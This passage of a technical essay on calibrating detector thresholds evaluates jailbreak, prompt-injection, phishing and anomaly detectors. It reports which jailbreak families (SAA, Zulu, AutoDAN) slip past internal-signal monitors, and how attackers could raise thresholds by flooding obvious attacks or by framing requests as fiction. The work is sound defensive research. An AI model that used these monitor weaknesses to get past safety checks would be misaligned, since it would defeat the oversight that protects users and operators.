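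Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' test on real detectors gives AUTC mixed support. They compared two methods, ODIN and SNGP, on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. With tinyImageNet images as the unfamiliar class, ODIN had the better AUROC (99.1% against 97.4%) and SNGP the better AUTC (26% against 34%, where lower is better). At thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images, ODIN missed 4% of the unfamiliar ones and SNGP missed 14%, so the detector with the better AUTC did worse at those thresholds. They leave open whether better separation makes a detector more robust.

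The advice to use one threshold for all test datasets is more useful. Researchers usually evaluate each unfamiliar dataset separately and may give each its own threshold. With separate thresholds, ODIN's false-alarm and miss rates could both be 4.7% on tinyImageNet and both be 18.5% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but no single threshold produces both results. With the threshold set to give 5% false alarms, ODIN missed 51% of the SVHN images.

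### Random scores that look skilled

Researchers can make a detector look better than it is even when they evaluate it without a threshold. Research on anomalies in time series, such as faults in the records of servers, spacecraft and water plants, shows how much better.

For years, researchers in this field used a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags a single moment of an anomaly, the evaluator counts the whole anomaly as detected. This is sensible in that one alert may be enough for an engineer to act, but it gives random scores many chances to hit a long anomaly. A detector that flags 1% of moments at random has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, probability of hitting an anomaly that lasts 500 moments. If 5% of all moments are anomalous, a hit yields an F1 of about 0.91.

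In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) found that random scores beat all seven published detectors on four of five datasets under point adjustment. On data from a water-distribution system, random scores had an F1 of 0.965 with the adjustment and 0.109 without it. The best published detector had an adjusted F1 of 0.855. Kim and colleagues proposed crediting a whole anomaly only if the detector flags a minimum share of it. They also recommended AUROC or the area under the precision-recall curve as additional metrics, because researchers were picking thresholds on the test data.

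In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random detectors could still do well on the replacements. The main test used 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly that typically takes up 0.34% of the series. For each series, Lyu took the best result from six real detectors as the reference, then made 41 attempts with detectors whose scores didn't depend on the data. These scores were noise, random walks, single spikes, regular spikes or a constant. The table gives the share of series on which the best of N attempts reached at least 90% of the reference.

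| Metric | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Precision-recall area | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |

Affiliation F1, one of the metrics designed to replace point adjustment, gives credit for alarms close in time to an anomaly. It is so lenient that a single random attempt typically scores 0.68.

AUROC is vulnerable here because an anomaly lasting 100 moments still amounts to roughly one target case. A random walk changes little over so short a stretch, so the whole anomaly gets nearly the same rank. If the anomaly's position is unrelated to the walk, that rank could be anywhere, and AUROC is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The best real detector typically had an AUROC of 0.99, so a random walk has to reach about 0.89 to succeed, which it does 11% of the time. Ten of Lyu's 41 attempts were random walks, and the chance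 that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or 69%, which is close to the 60% Lyu observed.

Noise gains much less from repetition because its scores at 100 anomalous moments are independent. Chance variation averages out, so the standard deviation of AUROC is only about 0.03. More anomalies would have a similar effect on random walks. With 20 well-separated anomalies in a series, the standard deviation would fall from 0.29 to about 0.06, and reaching 0.89 by luck would be practically impossible.

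Precision-recall area is harder to game with a random walk because the anomaly is so rare. Suppose a random walk happens to score the anomaly just below the top 10% of harmless moments. Its AUROC is 0.9, but a threshold low enough to catch the anomaly also flags all those harmless moments, and only about 3% of the alarms are correct. The walk would have to score the anomaly above nearly all harmless moments to match a good detector's precision.

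The protection is incomplete. Lyu repeated the test on other benchmarks, and with 41 attempts the random detectors reached the AUROC target on 18% to 60% of series and the precision-recall target on 5% to 14%. On one benchmark, they reached the target on 25% of series when the metric was a version of precision-recall area that tolerates small timing errors. The random detectors did worst on server data, where the real detectors were strongest.

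Lyu's figures are an upper limit on how much choosing a random seed can raise AUROC, because the best seed is chosen separately for each series. Using one seed for the whole archive allows a much smaller gain. Averaged over 250 series, a random walk's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the best of 41 seeds would reach only about 0.54. Lyu calls seed-shopping endemic in machine learning but doesn't measure how often it happens. The risk is greatest when a paper reports results on only a few series or tunes each one separately.

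### Choices that remain

Researchers can also raise AUROC by adding easy harmless cases. Suppose detectors X and Y are tested on another 900 harmless messages, such as requests for recipes, and both rank all of them below every attack. Both AUROCs rise from 0.8 to 0.98, although neither detector is better at telling attacks from the harmless messages that resemble them. Reporting TPR at a fixed false-alarm rate doesn't prevent this inflation. At 5% FPR, Y's TPR rises from 0% to 100%, because the 20 harmless messages ranked above its attacks are now 2% of the harmless total instead of 20%.

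Pooling datasets can raise a detector's AUROC even if the detector can't tell attacks from harmless messages within any of them. Suppose one collection contains 90 attacks and 10 harmless messages, and another contains 10 attacks and 90 harmless messages. A detector that scores every message in the first collection 1 and every message in the second 0 has an AUROC of 0.5 on each. On the pooled data its AUROC is 0.9, because its scores identify the collection and most of the attacks are in the first. Averaging the separate AUROCs avoids this error but hides differences in score level between collections, as it did for the detectors of AI-written text. A researcher who sees both numbers before deciding which to publish can pick the higher one.

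Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers on detecting unfamiliar images treat those images as the positive class, while others treat the familiar ones as positive. "FPR at 95% TPR" can therefore refer to either of two quantities, and some papers don't specify which.

Committing to a threshold in advance doesn't remove these choices, because none of them involves a threshold. It also doesn't stop a researcher from publishing only the best of several runs. Lyu recommends reporting a single run or stating how many runs the published result was chosen from. If the researcher also gives the average over all the runs, readers can see how much of the best result was luck.

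## Whether a threshold holds when the data change

A fixed threshold keeps its false-positive rate (FPR) only while harmless cases score as they did in the calibration set. Suppose the invented detector's users start writing longer messages, and the scores of both harmless and target cases rise by 0.5. AUROC stays at 0.95, but at the old threshold of 2.33 the FPR rises from 1% to about 3.4%. The TPR also rises, from 50% to 69%, so an operator who counted only the target cases caught would think the detector had improved.

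A shift can also affect one group and not the other:

| Change in scores | AUROC | FPR at 2.33 | TPR at 2.33 | TPR with the FPR reset to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Both groups rise by 0.5 | 0.95 | 3.4% | 69% | 50% |
| Only harmless scores rise by 0.5 | 0.90 | 3.4% | 50% | 31% |
| Only target scores fall by 0.5 | 0.90 | 1% | 31% | 31% |

If both groups' scores rise, moving the threshold to 2.83 restores both the original FPR and the original share of targets caught. If only harmless scores rise, the same move restores the 1% FPR, but the detector then catches 31% of targets because the two groups overlap more. If only target scores fall, the FPR doesn't change, so an operator who monitors only false alarms won't notice that the detector is catching fewer targets.

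The same shift in scores multiplies a low false positive rate (FPR) more than a high one. When harmless scores rise by 0.5, a 5% FPR grows by a factor of 2.5, a 1% FPR by 3.4 and a 0.1% FPR by 4.8. This makes the low rates that operators need when targets are rare the hardest to maintain.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured such shifts in four jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals. One is the linear probe. Another, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces (the changes it would make to the model's weights in training) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect examines activations related to refusal. As a baseline, they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to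 a language model. They ran all five on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, against twelve families of jailbreak.

Each threshold was set to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. False alarms were then counted on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real users.

| Detector | Lowest realised FPR among the four models | Highest |
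|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% | 19.8% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.2% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, but most pairings of detector and model exceeded that. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms than calibrating it on Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 pairings exceeded the FPR budget. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Moving thresholds between ToxicChat and WildChat produced smaller errors.

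Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold calibrated on them is too low. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the reason may be that 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts come from Dolly. The calibration set excludes those 300, but its Dolly prompts probably resemble them, much as factory images resemble the training images that PatchCore stores. That can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity uses no reference prompts and its false-positive rate was also well over budget.

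A detector looks stronger than it is when its false positive rate (FPR) exceeds the target. On Vicuna, the linear probe caught 77% of attacks with the Dolly threshold, at a realised FPR of 16.4%. With a threshold from ToxicChat, it caught 40%. Reporting the 77% as "TPR at 5% FPR", because the threshold gave 5% on the calibration set, would show nearly twice the detection rate that a real service could expect within its false-positive budget.

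### What recalibration exposes

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's realised FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But it also revealed that MTK missed almost all of some attack families:

| Model | Attack family | AUROC | TPR at a nominal 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3 | AutoDAN | 0.984 | 95.6% |
| Llama-2 | Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Mistral | SAA | 0.981 | 100% |
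| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Vicuna | SAA | 0.850 | 2.6% |

An AUROC of 0.918 means that an SAA prompt outscores about 92% of harmless prompts on average. If nearly all SAA prompts score close to that level, they fall just below the top 5% of harmless prompts, and a threshold that allows 5% false positives misses nearly all of them. If the two sets of scores had followed bell curves with the same AUROC, the TPR would have been about 55% at the realised FPR. The SAA prompts in the original test all contained the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a set with 850 different requests. MTK caught 0.7% of the prompts in this set on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna.

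The researchers distinguish ranking failures from operating-point failures. In a ranking failure, the detector doesn't rank the attacks above harmless prompts. For example, on SAA attacks against Llama-3, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.09 and the linear probe's was 0.59. In an operating-point failure, the overall ranking is good, but the attacks score below the threshold that the budget requires, as happened to MTK with SAA on the same model.

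No threshold within the false-alarm budget would have caught those SAA prompts, although the term "operating-point failure" could suggest that the threshold was misplaced. To catch them, either the operator must accept more false alarms (a rate of 7.6% would have worked on Llama-2) or the developer must change the scores. The fault lies in the top few percent of the ranking, where errors have almost no effect on AUROC.

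These gaps were common. Of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or higher and a TPR below 20%. Without SAA, nine still did, and in eight of those nine, Zulu was one of the missed families.

At a 1% false-alarm budget, the best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught an average of 41.6% of attacks across the twelve families. MTK had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, on the same model, but caught only 17.4%. Perplexity's average AUROC never exceeded 0.60, yet it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at the same budget. A service could therefore catch more attacks by combining a simple detector such as perplexity with an internal one than by using only the detector with the best average, although it would have to divide its false-alarm budget between them.

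The 1% results are based on very few false alarms. With 500 harmless test prompts, the realised FPRs ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, which is two to ten false alarms.

### Changing the reference prompts

A developer can also cause a shift by updating the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with ones resembling SAA. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold each time, so an outdated threshold does not explain the differences below. Each figure is a TPR at a nominal 5% FPR, averaged over three sets of reference prompts.

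| Model | SAA, original | SAA, control | SAA, SAA-like references | Other families, original | Other families, control | Other families, SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% | 0% | 71% | 61% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 44% | 36% | 32% | 47% | 42% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 1% | 100% | 56% | 56% | 49% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new references closed the SAA gap but modestly reduced detection of the other families. On Mistral, they slightly reduced detection of SAA and nearly eliminated detection of everything else. A developer who patched MTK against one attack and then confirmed that the FPR was still 5% would have missed this drop in detection.

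MTK's results also depend on random choices. When the researchers kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the reference prompts, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. In a related test that varied the whole random seed, average AUROC changed relatively little. The seeds in MTK's public release ranked first of about 50 by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. The released version is therefore not typical, though Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds.

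The study has several limits. It used published jailbreaks, whose creators were not trying to evade these detectors, so an attacker who adapts to them would probably evade them more often. Some versions of GradSafe and HiddenDetect are the researchers' own adaptations. WildChat's harmless labels come from an automatic process, and neither collection of real prompts represents every service. Detecting a prompt also doesn't necessarily prevent harm. When the researchers checked 40 responses that an automatic judge had labeled harmful, only three met their stricter standard of actionable harm. MTK's developers describe calibrating on part of their own validation data, so the Dolly thresholds test a common shortcut rather than the developers' own procedure.

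### Directions that transfer, thresholds that don't

The same mismatch appears outside jailbreak detection, in tools that check whether a text breaks a written rule. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a detector that scores a text by where a model's activations on it fall along the line between the average activations for compliant and violating texts. They fitted the line and the threshold in each of 20 domains, such as health privacy and financial regulation, and tested each fit on the other 19.

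The direction of the line transferred well between domains. AUROC averaged 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 between domains, and no pair of domains fell below 0.79. But a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in the others, and the 95th percentile was between 26% and 31%. Sampling error explains part of these high rates, because the smallest domain had only 16 pairs of test cases. Probabilities computed from the scores also transferred poorly. They differed from observed frequencies by an average of 2.3 percentage points within a domain and 15.6 between domains.

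The direction may transfer so well because it doesn't depend on the rules. Deleting the rule from the text raised AUROC by 0.003, and substituting a rule from another domain did no harm either, so the detector seems to respond to a general impression of wrongdoing. But a direction fitted to compliance data had an average AUROC of only 0.55 on ordinary safety data, such as toxic messages, and one fitted to safety data had 0.48 on compliance data. Both are near chance, so recalibrating the threshold wouldn't help.

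Sadhu and colleagues also tested guard models, which are language models that companies train to flag harmful content. At their built-in thresholds, these flagged few regulatory violations. Qwen3Guard caught 8% of them while clearing 99.8% of compliant cases. The researchers then reset each threshold using labelled cases from the domain, either ten pairs or all that were available:

| Guard model | AUROC | F1, built-in threshold | F1, ten pairs | F1, all calibration data |
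|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |

Sadhu and colleagues attribute most of the original failure to the thresholds. This explanation is convincing for Qwen3Guard, but the other gains are less impressive than they look. Half of the cases were violations, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667. Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier stayed below that even with all the calibration data. Recalibrating on ten pairs also lowered the F1 of a general-purpose language model used as a judge from 0.831 to 0.748.

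When two detectors of AI-written text were applied to essays from new sources, one detector's threshold failed and the other's held almost unchanged. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, trained detectors on a large collection of human and AI texts and chose two for a mock deployment in schools. One was a ModernBERT model with standard training, and the other was a larger DeBERTa model trained to maximise the area under the ROC curve in the region where TPR is high and FPR is low. They set both thresholds for 1% FPR on the collection's own student essays, then applied them to essays from other sources, including English learners at a South Korean university.

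| Detector | FPR, original essays | TPR, original essays | FPR, new essays | TPR, new essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 1.0% | 96.9% | 92.9% | 90.1% |
| DeBERTa | 1.0% | 96.2% | 3.0% | 89.0% |

A school that compared the two on the original essays would have had a slight reason to prefer ModernBERT, but when the data changed, ModernBERT wrongly flagged nearly every honest student. Its threshold was only 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 100, but raising it to 50 would still have left the FPR at 91.4%. Its ranking of the essays also got worse. On a version of the useful-corner measure that covers TPRs above 40% and FPRs below 30%, ModernBERT fell from 98 to 27 out of 100, while DeBERTa fell from 99 to 89.

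Thorat and Caines emphasise the training method, but the two detectors also differ in size and design. In their other results on the new essays, ModernBERT scored 50 with the special training, and DeBERTa scored 60 with standard training. The change of training and the change of model therefore both helped, and neither accounts for the whole difference.

### Calibration that follows the conditions

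An operator who knows which domain each case comes from can set a separate threshold for each domain. Suppose half of the invented detector's traffic comes from a domain where all scores are 0.5 higher. A single threshold of 2.65 keeps the overall FPR at 1%, but the FPR is 1.6% in the higher-scoring domain and 0.4% in the other. Separate thresholds give 1% in both and raise average detection from 47% to 50%. They require a calibration set for every domain and a reliable way to assign each case to a domain. Attackers who can influence that assignment, for instance by presenting a request as fiction, may be able to choose the more lenient threshold.

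Speaker verification has a more flexible version of this remedy. Scores there shift and stretch with the length of a recording and the conditions in which someone made it, and the verifier that Ferrer and colleagues trained on varied recordings adjusts its calibration to match. The usual calibration is

calibrated score = a × raw score + b

with the same a and b for every comparison. In their system, both values depend on how long the two recordings are and on six numbers that the system derives from each recording to represent its other conditions. It learns to produce these numbers from recordings with speaker labels, so nobody has to label the conditions. For longer recordings, a is generally larger, so the system expresses more confidence when it has heard more speech.

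This system outperformed both conventional systems on every dataset the researchers had kept out of development. The adaptive step brought no consistent benefit when they added it to an existing verifier and kept the rest frozen. The gains appeared only when they trained everything together. Training on varied data also made the system worse on recordings like those in VoxCeleb, a widely used collection of celebrity interviews. Its loss there was 16% higher than that of a version trained on VoxCeleb alone, though it did far better elsewhere. When the researchers moved two unfamiliar datasets from model selection into training, the results on new data got worse, because they no longer had unfamiliar recordings to help them choose a robust version.

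This kind of calibration can correct for a shift only if the input contains some sign of it and the training data included similar variation. Recording length is easy to measure, for example, but a new style of jailbreak may have no feature that reveals the shift as clearly.

Before choosing among these remedies, an operator needs to know how much the right threshold varies between data sources. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) propose a way to measure this in *GATE AI*, a developer's report on its own prompt-injection detector. For each source, they find the threshold that would give the target FPR and subtract the detector's single global threshold. They then take the standard deviation of these differences. A small standard deviation suggests that one threshold will work for all the sources.

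The spread in thresholds depends on the score scale, so the same spread can be trivial for one detector and serious for another. For example, in Goehausen and Sousa's report, the threshold with the best F1 varied from 0.20 to 0.65 across five random splits of the data, but F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. They call this "tight clustering", which describes the F1 values better than the thresholds. The realised FPR on each source is easier to interpret. At the global threshold, which kept the pooled FPR at 1%, their detector flagged 1.4% of one harmless collection and 2.7% of another, NotInject. Both collections had contributed to its training and threshold selection, so the FPR on a new source could be higher.

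### Recalibrating on live traffic

The most direct remedy is to reset the threshold using harmless cases from the service itself. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which covers detectors of manipulated inputs, gives a rule for doing this that keeps the FPR within the chosen limit on average. This guarantee requires calibration scores and future harmless scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the traffic changes, the guarantee no longer holds and the operator needs new harmless examples.

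Live traffic, however, is unlabeled and contains some attacks. Suppose the operator of the invented detector sets the threshold to flag the top-scoring 1% of all traffic. If attacks make up 1% of the traffic, they take up some of the highest scores and push the threshold up to 2.52. The FPR falls to 0.6% and the TPR to 42%. If attacks make up 10%, the threshold rises to 3.62 and the detector catches only 10% of them. The FPR stays below 1%, but the detector catches the smallest share of attacks when they are most frequent. An attacker could deliberately raise the threshold by sending many obvious attacks before the one that matters.

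*When Normality Shifts* (2026) tested resetting the threshold from unlabelled recordings in detectors of synthetic speech. On a stream without fakes, the reset threshold gave an FPR of 1.2% and a later TPR of 70.7%, the same as an oracle threshold. The frozen threshold gave 0.7% and 60.1%. When the stream contained fakes, the method remained usable as long as the fakes were rare and the calculation limited the influence of extreme scores.

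On a shifted dataset, the frozen threshold had an FPR of 20.2% and a TPR of 74.8%. Resetting the threshold brought the FPR back to about 1%, whatever the share of fakes in the stream, but the TPR fell to about 1.5%. An oracle threshold did no better, and random guessing at a 1% FPR would catch 1% of fakes. The reset threshold's resistance to contamination is therefore not a strength of the method, because so few fakes ranked near the top that they could hardly move the threshold.

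Prompt-injection detectors can fail in the same way. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reset thresholds on harmless documents from the same source as the attacks, which is the best an operator could do. For indirect injection, where the instructions arrive inside a document, harmless documents scored so high that one detector's threshold had to be set to the maximum score of 1.0 to keep the FPR at 1%. At that threshold, the detector missed 98.3% of attacks in one test and 99.3% in another.

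Operators can try to separate the two groups without labels. The phishing study *CyberCane* fitted two bell curves to the scores of unlabelled mail, treated the lower-scoring curve as legitimate, and set the threshold for a 1% FPR on that curve. On a recent collection of mail, conventional trained detectors still had FPRs of 5% to 10%, while the CyberCane detector stayed at or below 0.3% and caught 62% of phishing. On older collections, the best conventional detector had FPRs of 0.2% to 3.4%, and CyberCane had 1.7% to 3.9%. The method takes little effort and often helps, but it assumes that legitimate mail forms the lower-scoring curve, which nobody can check without labels.

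Adjusting the scores themselves can still help when a few of the images used for the adjustment show defects. *SPARC* (2026) adapts industrial inspection detectors to a new setting with two to eight images of good products. In a test with eight images, it still improved AUROC by an average of 4.4 percentage points when three images showed defective products, and by 1.3 when four did. AUROC measures ranking, so these gains don't show that a threshold would keep its FPR. The test also did not cover an unfiltered production stream.

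### Watching the alarm rate

An operator can always count alarms, even without labels. The share of traffic that sets off an alarm is

alarm rate = (1 − base rate) × FPR + base rate × TPR

At a base rate of 1%, the invented detector has an alarm rate of 1.5%. Suppose the alarm rate doubles to 3%. A wave of attacks may have raised the base rate to 4%, with the detector working exactly as before. The operator should then keep the threshold where it is or even lower it. Alternatively, the scores of harmless inputs may have risen by 0.37, which would increase the FPR to 2.5%, and the operator should then raise the threshold. An automatic rule that holds the alarm rate constant would raise the threshold in both cases, so during a wave of attacks it would let more of them through.

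The operator can tell the attack wave from the harmless shift by checking a random sample of alarms. About 68% of alarms would be correct during the attack wave, compared with 17% after the harmless shift, so a sample of 50 would be plenty. Multiplying the alarm rate by the share of alarms that are false also gives a good estimate of the FPR, since nearly all traffic is harmless.

A steady alarm rate is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose attacks make up 0.1% of traffic and attackers find a technique that cuts the TPR from 50% to 10%. In 100,000 requests, the number of alarms would fall from about 1,049 to 1,009, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. An operator who checked the alarms would see precision drop from 5% to 1%, but would have to review several hundred to be confident of the drop, which could also mean that there were fewer attacks.

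To find out what the detector misses, someone has to check traffic it didn't flag. At a base rate of 0.1% and a TPR of 50%, only about one unflagged request in 2,000 is an attack, so random checks take a lot of work. Checking requests just below the threshold takes less, and it would have found the SAA prompts that MTK narrowly missed on Llama-2. It wouldn't find attacks that score like ordinary requests. For those, the operator can regularly run known attacks through the detector and record the TPR for each family, though this doesn't test the threshold against new techniques.

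## How to choose a threshold, and how much data it takes

An operator setting a threshold, or resetting one after the data have changed, can start from a limit on false alarms, the harm from each type of error, the number of alarms staff can review, or the share of targets the detector must catch. Each starting point requires different information, but all require a finished detector. In *ConformalGuard*, a study of phishing filters, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) recommend freezing the whole scoring procedure before calibrating it on fresh legitimate mail. After any change to the model or its prompt, the operator has to score a new calibration set and reset the threshold.

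### Starting from a false-alarm budget

Suppose an operator will accept alarms on at most 1% of harmless cases and has 1,000 harmless cases for calibration. The obvious threshold is the empirical quantile, the score that exactly ten of them exceed. The true false positive rate (FPR) at that threshold can exceed 1%, because the top 1% of a sample rarely matches the top 1% of the population. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets with about 500 harmless scores each and set a threshold on each to keep the FPR at or below 5%. About half of the thresholds had a true FPR above 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

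The conformal quantile makes a small correction. If a new harmless case comes from the same source as the 1,000 calibration cases, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in their joint ranking. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 10 in 1,001, just under 1%. The detector raises an alarm only for cases that would land there, which leaves nine calibration scores above the threshold instead of ten. In general, it raises an alarm when

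(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this rule keeps the FPR within budget only on average over calibration sets. An "unlucky" set can produce too many false alarms for as long as the threshold stays in use. The FPR from a single set follows a beta distribution, with a relative spread of roughly 1/√(n × budget), where n is the number of harmless cases in the set. Even with 1,600 harmless cases and a 1% budget, about 3% of calibration sets would give an FPR above 1.5%.

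Tong and colleagues' rule limits the risk of drawing such a set. The threshold is the k-th lowest of n harmless scores. Its true FPR exceeds the budget α only if it lies below the point that a share α of all harmless scores exceed. For that to happen, at least k of the n calibration scores must fall below that point, and each does so with probability 1 − α. The binomial distribution then gives

P(FPR > α) ≤ sum over i from k to n of C(n, i) × (1 − α)^i × α^(n − i)

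where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the budget α and the acceptable risk δ of exceeding it, such as 1% and 5%.
2. Collect n harmless cases from the traffic that the detector will screen, leaving out any that helped to train or select it.
3. Score the cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Find the smallest k for which the sum is at most δ.
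5. Set the threshold at the k-th score, and raise an alarm only for scores strictly above it.
6. Measure both error rates on new cases. If the detector catches too few targets, look for a better detector.

With 1,000 harmless cases, a 1% budget and a 5% risk, k is 996. The table applies the three rules to the invented detector.

| Rule | Calibration scores above threshold | Average FPR | Chance that FPR exceeds 1% | TPR at the average FPR |
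|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 10 | 1.10% | 58% | 52% |
| Conformal quantile | 9 | 1.00% | 46% | 50% |
| Neyman-Pearson, 95% confidence | 4 | 0.50% | 3% | 40% |

The added confidence lowers the detection rate by about ten percentage points, but the loss is smaller with more data. With 10,000 harmless cases, the Neyman-Pearson rule leaves 83 scores above the threshold, the average FPR is 0.84%, and the detector catches about 48% of targets.

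### The smallest useful calibration set

The safest threshold the rule can choose is the highest harmless score. If even that score fails the test, *Neyman-Pearson classification*, a 2018 follow-up to the work of Tong and colleagues, points out that no lower one can pass. The highest of n scores gives an FPR above α only if all n scores fall in the bottom 1 − α of the population, which has probability (1 − α)^n. The operator therefore needs

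n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, this requires at least 59 harmless cases for a 5% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These minimums assume that no calibration score is above the threshold. For the 1% budget, using 299 cases gives an average FPR of only 0.33%, and the invented detector would catch about 35% of targets. A single attack mislabelled as harmless could also have the highest score and raise the threshold. Allowing one score above the threshold takes 473 cases, and allowing four takes 913.

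The conformal rule can set a 1% threshold with only 99 harmless cases, again by placing it at the highest score, but 37% of such sets would give an FPR above 1%. With the 200 prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues used for calibration, even a threshold at the highest score would give an FPR above 1% in 13% of sets, and with the 41 harmless validation prompts available to Akinrele and Gowda, it would in 66%.

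Choosing among several detectors takes more data. If an operator calibrates five detectors on the same harmless cases and then picks the one that catches the most attacks, that detector may have won because its threshold came out too low. Giving each detector a fifth of the 5% risk solves this, and raises the minimum for a 1% budget from 299 harmless cases to 459.

All these numbers depend on the calibration cases being independent and on future harmless cases resembling them. For example, 299 messages from six users are not independent. If an AI-text detector is calibrated on text from before language models, future human-written text may not resemble it, because people now write about different things. *VoteAlign* (2026) applies the Neyman-Pearson rule to a detector of images that attackers have subtly altered, and it limits its guarantee to the population that supplied the calibration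 images.

Tied scores cause a different problem. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to estimate the probability that each email was phishing, and it used only 11 different values. With a 1% FPR budget, a threshold tuned on validation data gave an FPR of 4.0%, while the conformal threshold gave 0.8% and lowered recall from 94% to 88%. Bista and colleagues credit conformal calibration for the lower FPR, but with their 2,000 calibration emails, the plain and conformal quantiles differ by only one rank. The gap more likely comes from how emails tied at the threshold were handled, or from differences between the validation and calibration emails.

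GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, which limited the conformal rule to a threshold with an FPR of 0.1%. At that threshold, the filter caught 56% of phishing and spam. Averaging three randomly varied answers per email produced 105 different scores and raised recall to 73%, at an FPR of 0.5%. An operator whose detector gives coarse scores may therefore gain more from finer scores than from a better calibration rule.

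### Starting from known costs

An operator who knows the costs and the base rate can apply the Bayes threshold, provided that the scores are calibrated probabilities or likelihood ratios. Otherwise, the operator can search for the best threshold on labelled data:

1. Write down the cost of a miss, the cost of a false alarm, and the expected base rate.
2. Measure the miss rate and the FPR at each candidate threshold on calibration cases of both classes.
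3. Choose the threshold with the lowest value of base rate × miss cost × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm cost × FPR.
4. Repeat the calculation with other plausible costs and base rates, to see how far the threshold moves.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a similar search for Google DeepMind's detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a weight of 50 to the FPR on ordinary prompts, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the FPR on harmless security questions, where they were willing to accept more false positives. Their validation data contained ordinary prompts and short attacks but no harmless security questions, so only the first two weights affected the threshold. In the final tests, their chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of short security questions, and missed 8.6% of short attacks.

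Because these weights apply to error rates, the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss depends on the base rate, as it does with a fixed false-alarm rate. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the ratio of 10 to 1 makes one miss count as much as 100 false alarms.

The search needs examples of attacks as well as harmless cases, and it fails if future attacks get different scores. Kramár and colleagues' probe, for example, missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. With few examples, the search fits the threshold to noise.

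### The costs implied by F1 and Youden's index

Many researchers choose the threshold that maximises F1 or Youden's index (TPR − FPR). Both measures implicitly give a weight to misses, but neither uses a false-alarm budget, a review capacity or a required detection rate.

Maximising Youden's index is the same as minimising the sum of the miss rate and the FPR. This minimises expected loss only if one miss is as bad as (1 − base rate) / base rate false alarms. That is 99 false alarms at a base rate of 1% and 999 at 0.1%.

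The cost implied by F1 takes one more step to find. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (targets + alarms)

Flagging one more case adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, if the case is a target with probability p, adds 2p to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises only if p is greater than F1/2, so at the best threshold, p equals half the maximum F1. An operator who knows how harmful each kind of error is would choose that threshold only if a miss were as harmful as 2/F1 − 1 false alarms. That is 1.2 false alarms when the maximum F1 is 0.9, and nine when it is 0.2. The implied harm of a miss thus depends on how good the detector is, although the actual harm from a missed attack does not.

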